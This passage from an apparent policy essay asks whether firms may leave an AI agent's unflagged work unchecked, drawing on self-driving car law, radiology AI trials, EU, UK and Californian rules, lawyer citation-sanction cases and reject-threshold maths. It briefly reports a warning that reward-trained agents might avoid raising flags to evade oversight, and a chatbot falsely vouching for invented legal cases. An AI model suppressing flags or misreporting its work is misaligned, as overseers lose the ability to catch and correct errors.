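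Suppose dirt covers a sensor, and the car fails to issue a demand and drives through a red light. The user has committed no offence, though in court they would have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. The company behind the car, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is answerable instead. The Act requires rules to ensure that this company has a good reputation, sound finances and general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. The government can order it to fix the problem, compensate other road users and pay a penalty, and can suspend the car's authorisation.

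The government only has to show that the car did something that would have been an offence if a human had been in control, not that anyone at the company was careless. Offences that depend on the driver's state of mind are excluded. Parliament has therefore avoided deciding whether software can be negligent.

Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, a law firm's commentary, describes the company as primarily responsible for the car's offences. That is a fair summary, but if the car runs the red light, the company faces penalties from a regulator, not a conviction. The Act reserves criminal punishment for companies and managers who hide or falsify safety information, with up to 14 years in prison if this leads to a death or serious injury. Compensation falls under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay people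 hurt while the car is driving itself and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

None of this protects anyone yet, because the government can't authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government didn't publish its draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), for consultation until June. The draft leaves the handover to the user-in-charge for other rules, so nobody knows yet how many seconds a user will have. CMS, another law firm, expects the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). For now, companies still put people in the car to watch it. Drivers stayed on board when Uber and the software company Wayve began offering London's first autonomous rides in September 2026, according to *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis,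 2026).

### The German driver has to notice more

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has let a driver turn away from the traffic while an automated system drives. The manufacturer must declare that the system can recognise when a human needs to take over and can alert the driver in good time. But whoever switched the system on is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over at any moment.

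Section 1b requires the driver to take over without delay when the system prompts them to. The same duty applies when the driver recognises, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

Suppose a manufacturer's instructions rule out using the system in heavy snow, and it begins to snow so hard that anyone awake in the car would see it. The system gives no warning and keeps driving. A German driver has to take over anyway, whereas a British user-in-charge could wait for a transition demand. If the problem is a hidden sensor fault that nobody could have noticed, neither has done anything wrong.

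| What happens | Great Britain, once the Act is working | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car gives no warning and nothing looks wrong | The user commits no driving offence, and the authorised company faces sanctions for the car's infractions | The driver has not broken the duty to take over |
| The car gives no warning but the need to take over is obvious | The same, unless the car was obviously unsafe when the user switched the feature on | The driver has broken the duty to take over |
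| The car gives a warning and the person doesn't respond | The protection lasts until the transition period ends | The driver breaks the duty by not taking over without delay |

German law protects accident victims separately from all this. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that the car's keeper, usually its owner, must pay for the damage even if nobody was at fault, and that a failure in the automated system is no excuse. The law also presumes the driver was at fault, but the driver can avoid liability by proving they took proper care. To help settle such disputes, the car must record when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over, so a driver who says the car gave no warning can point to a record.

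In practice the keeper's insurer pays the victim and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The research service says these claims often fail because insurers have limited access to the car's data and struggle to prove the software was faulty. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

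Few Germans have used the permission to look away. The authorities have approved two systems, one from Mercedes-Benz for speeds up to 95 km/h and one from BMW for up to 60 km/h. Each cost about €6,000 extra. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their systems, and press reports attributed this to high costs and weak demand. So the law has been in force for nine years but has had little testing on the road.

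Since 2021 Germany has also allowed driverless cars in approved areas. A person called the technical supervisor can switch the car off or approve an unusual manoeuvre, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The supervisor's main duties begin when the car sends a signal. If the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, or loses its radio link, it must stop in the safest place it can find and turn on its hazard lights. The supervisor's role is close to the one the tax firm wants for its accountants, who deal with flags and leave everything else alone. As of April 2026, though, no car in Germany had an operating permit of this kind.

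A court judging the tax firm would probably find the German duty more natural than the British immunity, because it resembles the rule that someone who relies on a helper must not ignore signs that the helper is failing. Parliament could be more generous to the British user because it had made a company with sound finances responsible for the car. Under the German duty, the firm could not accept an unflagged return claiming a refund ten times the client's salary if a partner had seen the figure. But the German driver sits in the car and has to stay alert, so will usually notice obvious signs, whereas nobody at the firm looks at the unflagged returns.

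### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. Some software can now report chest X-rays itself when it rates them as normal with high confidence, leaving the others to a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for one such system, ChestLink, in 2022. If the software raises no concern and reports an X-ray as normal, no radiologist looks at the image.

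*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) estimated how a commercial system would perform if hospitals used it this way. Three specialist radiologists labelled each of 1,529 adults' X-rays from four Danish hospitals, finding 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. The software passed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, a miss rate of 0.9%. One of those 10 was among the 617 X-rays with critical findings.

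The software achieved this by also sending most of the normal X-rays to a radiologist. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), or about 8% of the whole sample. A hospital that used it would save its radiologists a modest amount of reading.

The 0.9% figure is misleading for a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared. The software cleared 130 X-rays, and ten of them, or one in 13, were abnormal. The proportion is so high because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in the sample were abnormal. A clinic that mostly saw healthy people could expect a much lower proportion from the same software.

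The radiologists who had originally reported these X-rays did worse by the same standard, identifying 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. They may have left out old or trivial changes on purpose, so the comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, but human readers do miss things too. The study used old images, and nobody's treatment depended on the software's decisions, so it could not show what happens to patients when a hospital stops reading the cleared X-rays.

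### One reader or two

The evidence from breast screening is better, but the software there has less to decide. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed only one reader.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups and excluded 19 from the analysis. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University, which helped to fund the trial, explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

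A low score therefore never cleared a woman on its own. It replaced the second radiologist, and the first still read the mammogram.

In the early results, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and screening found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But neither figure shows how many cancers the new method missed. To find that out, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Some of these cancers grow after the mammogram, so screening did not miss all of them.

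The final results came out in January 2026. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (roughly 82 cases), and the control group had 1.76 (roughly 93). The trial met its aim of showing that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that the method reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between the two rates, but it rests on about 11 cases. With counts of this size, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 13 cases in either direction. The trial is good evidence that the method did not miss many more cancers, and only weak evidence that it missed fewer.

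Screening in the AI group also had a higher sensitivity, which is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, sensitivity was 80.5% against 73.8%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, 338 against 262. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but some might never have caused any harm.

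The trial compared two complete routines, so it doesn't show how reliable a low score is by itself. The marks on the images may have made the single radiologist more effective, which could have made up for the loss of the second. A hospital that used only the risk scores could not assume the same results, and the trial did not test dropping both radiologists for low scores.

### Would an office AI agent qualify?

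The cars and the imaging software each do a narrow task, and somebody measures how often they fail. An outside body approves them, somebody identifiable is liable when they go wrong, and people keep checking them after release. The tax firm's AI agent falls short on most of these points, though the firm could improve nearly all of them.

The X-ray software answers one question about one type of image, and a British authorisation will specify where and when a car may drive itself. A general-purpose AI agent could face any question in the tax code. The firm could narrow the task by filing a return unread only if it contains nothing but wages from one employer and interest from one bank. It should sort the returns by a fixed rule, because otherwise the AI agent would be deciding when its own silence can be relied on. Under that rule, the return with the payment from the client's brother would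 go to an accountant, however confident the AI agent was that the money was a gift.

The firm also has to know how often the AI agent misses errors. The Danish researchers had three specialists label every X-ray, and the Swedish ones waited two years. The firm can't wait, because the tax authority doesn't examine every return and many errors will never come to light. It would have to have an accountant read a random sample of unflagged returns. The result would apply only to the version of the AI agent that prepared those returns, so the firm would need a new sample whenever the provider changed the underlying model.

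Outside approval is the condition the firm can't meet by itself. No regulator has examined the firm's AI agent and decided that returns without a flag are safe to file unread. The provider's tests don't replace that approval, since the provider wants to sell the product. Singapore's IMDA framework advises organisations but doesn't license AI agents, and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some high-risk systems, doesn't let a missing flag stand in for review.

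The firm might argue that it shouldn't need a licence, because a wrong tax return is less serious than a car crash or a missed cancer and the client can usually correct it. Lower stakes do justify a lighter form of approval, such as a professional body's standard for simple returns, and perhaps a higher miss rate. But even with lower stakes, a firm that has never measured its miss rate can't say what level of risk it has accepted.

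Nobody has settled in advance who will pay for the tax firm's mistakes, which depends on the wording of its engagement letter and of the provider's terms. The position is clearer for self-driving cars. In Britain, the car's company must have sound finances before the car drives itself, and in Germany the keeper is liable from the start. It is less clear in medical imaging, though a patient whose cleared X-ray showed a tumour would probably claim against the hospital, which may well owe a non-delegable duty. It would be simpler for the tax firm to promise to cover any penalty on an unflagged return and to insure itself against the cost. An insurer would presumably want to see the miss rate before setting a price.

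The firm can do some of the checking after release. The British government must publish a yearly report on how authorised cars perform and look into incidents that might call for sanctions. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless car must store data on accidents and near misses and hand it over if the authorities ask. Checking a monthly sample of unflagged returns would help, but the firm prepares only 1,000 returns a year, so a rare type of error might not appear in the sample. The provider could spot such an error much sooner if its customers reported the mistakes they found and it shared them with its other customers.

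The firm should also copy the driving rules on timing. A transition demand has to give the user enough time to take over, and the car has to cope safely if nobody does. If the tax AI agent flags a return an hour before the deadline, no accountant can investigate it properly. Filing the return anyway would defeat the purpose of the flag, and holding it back could lead to the kind of penalty Robert Boyle had to pay. So the firm would need to prepare the returns well before the filing date and have enough accountants free to deal with the flags.

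## What AI law and professional rules require of deployers

Several sets of rules affect whether an office may wait for its AI agent to flag work for checking. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, data protection law restricts decisions in which no human takes part, and professional rules set out when lawyers and tax advisers should check work themselves. British law will protect a person in a self-driving car who waits for the car to signal that it needs help, but no statute gives the same protection to an office that waits for a flag from its AI agent.

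Many of these rules concern decisions about individuals. Suppose, for example, that a recruitment agency has an AI agent screen 1,000 job applicants. The agent shortlists or rejects the applicants it is sure about and flags the others for a recruiter. Nobody looks at the unflagged applications.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for the sensitive purposes listed in its Annex III. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an AI agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices or does similar accounting work, unless the work involves judging someone's creditworthiness. The oversight rules would therefore cover the recruitment agency but probably not the tax firm.

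Article 14 mainly binds providers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too readily on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias;
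- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 14 refers to "natural persons", so the agency can't appoint the AI agent, or a second one, as the overseer.

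Neither article generally requires a human to read every output. Article 14 makes one exception, for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate. The Act has no similar rule for recruitment, which suggests that it leaves room for selective checking.

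Even so, the agency's arrangement probably falls short. Its recruiters are supposed to notice when the system goes wrong, but they see only the applicants that the AI agent has flagged. If the agent confidently rejects good candidates because it misreads foreign qualifications, the recruiters have the authority to override those rejections but no way to find out about them. The agency would have a better case if its recruiters could see every decision and regularly read a sample of the unflagged ones.

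The agency has some time to change its process because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

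Officials have given little guidance on AI agents in the meantime. The Act doesn't define the term, and the European Commission calls its thinking about them "only preliminary". Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, treat human oversight as a requirement for those systems, so the agency's system would still be high-risk if a human reviewer were added. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, could lead an AI agent to evade oversight. For instance, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to avoid flags that cause delays.

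The Act's warning about automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act relies too much on providers to deal with the problem, and that the new duty will be hard to enforce. The recruitment agency's own choices matter at least as much as the provider's. The agency decides how many applications each recruiter handles and how long they have, and even a recruiter who understands automation bias may approve a long list without checking it properly at the end of the day.

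### Decisions that no human makes

Data protection law already applies, and it depends more directly on whether a human took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

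There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to put their case, contest the decision and have a human step in.

Each applicant the AI agent rejects without flagging the case to a recruiter has therefore received a solely automated decision, even though the agent could have flagged it. The agency needs one of the exceptions for every such applicant, and a low error rate isn't one of them.

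The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) suggests that the agency may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter press the button. Lawyers usually call this judgment of the EU's highest court SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how it had reached her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

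The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the score played "a determining role" in the lender's choice. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The judges also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by splitting the process in two. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it would not count as having made one, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

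If the agency's recruiter rejects everyone the AI agent recommends rejecting, then by the reasoning in SCHUFA the recommendation is the real decision and the recruiter only carries it out. A court would have to extend SCHUFA to reach that result, because the case involved two companies and part of the reasoning depended on their being separate. But the main point, that a decision can be automated even if a human later acts on it, applies equally to a single organisation.

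Article 22 is harder to apply to the tax firm. The firm's AI agent handles the client's personal data, and treating the payment from the client's brother as a gift could change how much tax the client pays. But the firm prepares a return on the client's behalf, and the tax authority can reject the figures, so the firm may not be making a "decision" about the client.

The EU may change these rules too. According to the law firm Garrigues, as of July 2026 a separate law that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval.

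### Why spot checks don't count as human involvement

The United Kingdom has changed its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

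The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained that phrase in March in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer must understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. The ICO says ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked.

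Under this guidance, if an agency's recruiter reads only the flagged applications and a random sample of the others, the agency's decisions on the rest are solely automated. The agency may lawfully make these decisions if it tells applicants about them and lets applicants respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health information.

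These safeguards rely on the rejected applicant to raise a problem that the AI agent didn't flag. That may work if she knows she has the required qualification and can see that the agent overlooked it, but it works much less well if she receives a polite rejection and doesn't know that other applicants with similar records got interviews.

Many employers don't realise that they are making automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it spoke to thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions. In one of its case studies, the software scores each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review them all, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made the final click. It wants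 human involvement to cover "every candidate, not just those who score highly".

Similarly, the recruitment agency's recruiters give real attention to applicants the AI agent flags and none to those it confidently rejects. The agent therefore determines what kind of decision each applicant gets, and this can differ between two people applying for the same job.

The ICO allows that a human can make a decision in advance by setting a simple rule for software to apply. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that choice, the shop has made the decision. Similarly, the agency could probably have software reject all applicants without a driving licence for a driving job. But if the AI agent infers from someone's career history that they lack commitment, it is evaluating the person, and the agency can't claim to have made that judgement when it wrote the instructions.

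The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was still draft guidance when the ICO opened its consultation. It says that it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### California's three-part test

California will apply a similar rule from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Littler, employers who use automated technology to make employment decisions without meaningful human involvement must assess the risks, notify people beforehand, and respect certain rights to opt out and to see information. The rule generally covers only medium-sized and large businesses.

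They apply where technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

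Before the rules became final, some businesses asked for the same freedom that the recruitment agency wants. They proposed that a reviewer should be equipped to analyse results "when appropriate", without having to review each one. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the request in *FSOR Appendix B*, which records its replies to comments. It accepted that a reviewer need not study all the available information, but said elsewhere that analysing the output includes taking the time needed to do it properly.

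Another commenter objected that the rules could cover AI agents that automate routine business tasks. The regulator answered that the rules will cover an AI agent if a business uses it to make a significant decision about a consumer. So the rules would cover the agency's screening, but probably not an AI agent that only arranged the interviews.

Other critics thought the regulator had been too lenient. An earlier draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, and they feared that companies could now escape the rules by adding a token reviewer. They said businesses had already done this to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The regulator replied that a business can't certify itself out of the rules. That is legally correct, but someone still has to find out how long a reviewer spent on an application.

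### Singapore puts the checkpoints first

Singapore's framework is specifically for AI agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as voluntary and notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. But the framework comes closer than the European or American rules to specifying who should decide when a human reviews an agent's work. The organisation should decide this in advance, and IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

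In its framework, IMDA also advises that the system should refuse an AI agent's action by default if the agent asks for approval and nobody is available, or if no approval policy exists for that action.

One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that uses an AI agent to handle requests to its own IT department. Before starting, it scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then divided the work into three tiers:

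| Share of requests | Examples | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, with no engineer involved |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a solution for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a selection of the 60% of requests that no engineer sees every two weeks, using the AI agent's record of how it classified each request and how confident it was. The company decided where it could tolerate mistakes before the agent handled anything, and it doesn't assume that the unreviewed work is correct.

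One weakness is that the AI agent judges how urgent and complex each request is before resolving it or sending it to a human. People set the tiers, but the agent's reading of a request can still affect whether a person sees it. An employee who asks for "access to the payroll folder" may need a change to permissions, which the agent isn't allowed to make. If the agent treats this as an ordinary access request, nobody may notice until the next audit. Dayos says mistakes in this tier are reversible, but an employee who has read salaries will still know them after the access is withdrawn.

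The tax firm would have the same problem if it required an accountant to review every payment from a relative, because the AI agent would first have to recognise that the payer was the client's brother.

### Lawyers must read what they file

Professional rules distinguish between kinds of work more than most AI laws do. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises lawyers on using generative AI under the association's model rules, which most US states use as the basis for their own. It doesn't bind courts, but lawyers and disciplinary bodies take such opinions seriously.

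Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. The tax firm wants to do something similar with its returns, but the lawyer relies on her own test of the tool, not on the absence of a warning about a particular contract.

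The opinion is stricter about court papers. Before filing anything, a lawyer must review the AI's output, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any mistakes. Under the duty to supervise, the opinion also requires lawyers who manage a firm to set clear policies on AI use, and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow their professional obligations when using it.

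In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief without checking its citations, and several of the cases it cited did not exist. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to find precedents for the brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of them. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it said that it was, and that the others were also real and could be found in reputable legal databases.

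Schwartz told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. Judge Castel said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. He found that both men had acted in bad faith, largely because they kept defending the cases after the airline and the court had questioned them. He fined them and their firm $5,000, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

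So the claim of good faith failed on the facts, and the court did not hold that an honest belief in AI output could never matter. But honesty would not have made the brief acceptable. LoDuca honestly trusted a colleague of many years and still broke the rule on signing court papers, much as Ray LeFlore had. ChatGPT had also expressly vouched for its own work. If that assurance could not replace looking up the cases, the absence of a flag hardly could.

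In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the drafts of his briefs, ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors, and filed them without reading them through. Of 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief, 21 were invented. He said he hadn't known that AI might fabricate quotations. The California Court of Appeal fined him $10,000 and said that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

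The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because their lawyers had not reported the invented quotations either. The software had also given no warning about them.

Relying on someone else's AI-assisted work is no safer than relying on AI directly. In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor used legal research that his client had produced with the help of AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator and called on the profession's leaders to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes.

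A firm's precautions can still protect it from punishment. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case after one had added ChatGPT's citations to court papers and nobody had verified the citations. She did not punish their firm because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct. The tax firm could likewise cite its own controls.

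Businesses outside the legal profession have also denied responsibility for their software's output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its accuracy. The customer had no warning from the chatbot that its answer might be wrong, and the airline was in a much better position than he was to find out.

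### A more flexible rule for tax advisers

The rules of the tax firm's own profession may allow it more discretion. The US Treasury's rules for tax practitioners (Circular 230) require due diligence in preparing returns. They presume that a practitioner who relied on another person's work was diligent if the practitioner used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person.

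An AI agent isn't a person, so the presumption may not apply to it, but the four verbs describe well what a regulator might expect by analogy. The firm engaged the agent when it chose the product, and arguably trained it by writing its instructions. However, the firm has done nothing to evaluate the agent's unflagged returns, and it supervises only the work that the agent flags. Regularly reading a sample of the unflagged returns would partly meet both requirements.

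This rule could allow selective checking because, unlike the lawyers' rule on citations, it doesn't require a practitioner to verify each item personally. People at the firm would still have to decide how much to check and be able to show why that was reasonable.

### Fixed checkpoints and empty approvals

These rules require humans to make a few checks, however confident an AI agent is. In the EU, two people must confirm a remote biometric match before most deployers can act on it. An American lawyer must verify the legal authorities cited in a court filing. A deployer should build such checks into its procedures and not let the AI agent decide whether they apply. The rules leave more to judgement for summarising contracts, preparing tax returns and resetting passwords, and data protection law lets deployers choose between real human involvement and safeguards for the person affected.

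Some people think that fixed checkpoints do little good, because requiring approval doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks about the decision. The manager who glanced at the red candidates, for example, had approved every rejection. IMDA recognises this risk and suggests recording how often reviewers reject or change an AI agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who almost never intervenes may be approving actions automatically.

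As with Claude Code's permission requests, though, a low rate of intervention doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If only one in 200 of an AI system's decisions is wrong, a perfect reviewer will change only one in 200. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, the deployer would have to know which decisions were wrong, for example by having someone else check a sample independently.

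Fixed checkpoints don't have to interrupt people constantly. IMDA's case study from the Chinese technology company Tencent describes a coding tool, CodeBuddy, that doesn't ask before reading a file. By default, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a command of an approved type later looks suspicious, the tool can ask again. Users see fewer requests, but they depend on the tool to recognise suspicious commands.

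The complaint about empty approvals is a good argument against asking people to approve more than they can examine, but a weaker one for leaving everything to the AI agent. Even a quick glance at an application might catch a rejection letter addressed to the wrong person, and that chance is lost if nobody opens the application. But empty approvals also do harm, because they create a record suggesting that a human judged each case when nobody did.

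Suppose the recruitment agency can spare one recruiter for an eight-hour day. If the recruiter reviews all 1,000 applicants, each gets less than 30 seconds, hardly enough to read a CV. If the recruiter reads only 50 flagged applications and 50 random ones, each gets nearly five minutes. In Britain, under the ICO's draft guidance, the other 900 applicants would then have received automated decisions, and the agency would have to tell them so and give them a way to reach a human.

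## How much the absence of a flag proves

Whether a deployer can reasonably leave unflagged work unread depends on how often that work is wrong, how much a mistake costs and how much checking costs. The tax firm can estimate all three.

### When an AI agent should ask

Take a single return. Let *p* be the probability that the AI agent has prepared it correctly, *c* the cost of having an accountant check it, and *w* the cost of an error that nobody catches. If the agent flags the return, the firm pays *c*. If it doesn't, the firm pays nothing when the return is right and *w* when it is wrong, which averages (1 − *p*)*w*. Staying silent is therefore cheaper when

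(1 − *p*)*w* < *c*, or in other words *p* > 1 − *c*/*w*.

The escalation threshold, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls τ and leaves the deployer to set, is 1 − *c*/*w*. If a check costs $20 and an undetected error costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.99, so an agent that is 97% sure of a return should still flag it. If an undetected error costs only $80, the threshold is 0.75.

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a system declines to classify a case, or "rejects" it, when its best guess isn't likely enough to be right. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases the system rejects at each threshold. In principle, the tax firm could use this to work out, without reading any returns, how many of the unflagged ones are wrong, but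 only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of a check to vary from case to case. A complicated return might take $300 of an accountant's time. If an error in it still cost $2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.85, and the agent should let more doubtful work through because checking it is expensive. A firm that finds this alarming probably thinks that errors in complicated returns cost more than $2,000, and it should use the higher figure in the formula.

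Two related methods relax these assumptions. Selective prediction is useful when nobody can quantify the harm from an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user choose a maximum error rate, then use examples with known answers to find a confidence threshold that keeps errors within that limit with high probability. They report coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The confidence scores have to rank cases well but needn't be accurate probabilities. Learning to defer allows for a human who also makes mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if only accuracy matters, the system should hand over a case when its own chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. They train the model and the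 deferral rule together, so the model can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly.

### What overconfidence does to the threshold

Suppose the tax firm's agent overstates every probability by 0.03. It flags a return only when its estimate is below 0.99, so it doesn't flag any return whose real probability of being right is at least 0.96. A return at 0.96 costs the firm $80 on average if nobody reads it, and $20 if somebody does.

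DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant bias μ turns a threshold of τ into one of τ − μ, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that understated its probabilities by 0.03 could never report more than 0.97, so it would flag all 1,000 returns.

The damage also grows with the cost of an error. On the most doubtful return that a biased agent lets through, the firm loses μ*w* more than a check would have cost, which is $60 when an error costs $2,000 and $2.40 when it costs $80. Raising the threshold can't fully correct the bias. Since no agent can report more than 100%, this one would report 100% for every return with a real probability of being correct of 0.97 or more, including many that it should flag.

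Real biases are rarely constant. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data. The tax firm could set one threshold for bank interest and a higher one for payments from relatives, but it would first need to know how often the agent is right about each. It also can't assume that the agent follows the chosen threshold, since the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested behaved as though they had very different thresholds.

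### What the firm learns from 894 missing flags

Suppose that 80 of the firm's 1,000 returns are wrong. The agent flags 60 of these, along with 46 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Checking the 106 flagged returns costs $2,120 and finds errors that would have cost $120,000. But 20 of the 894 unflagged returns, or about 2.2%, also contain errors.

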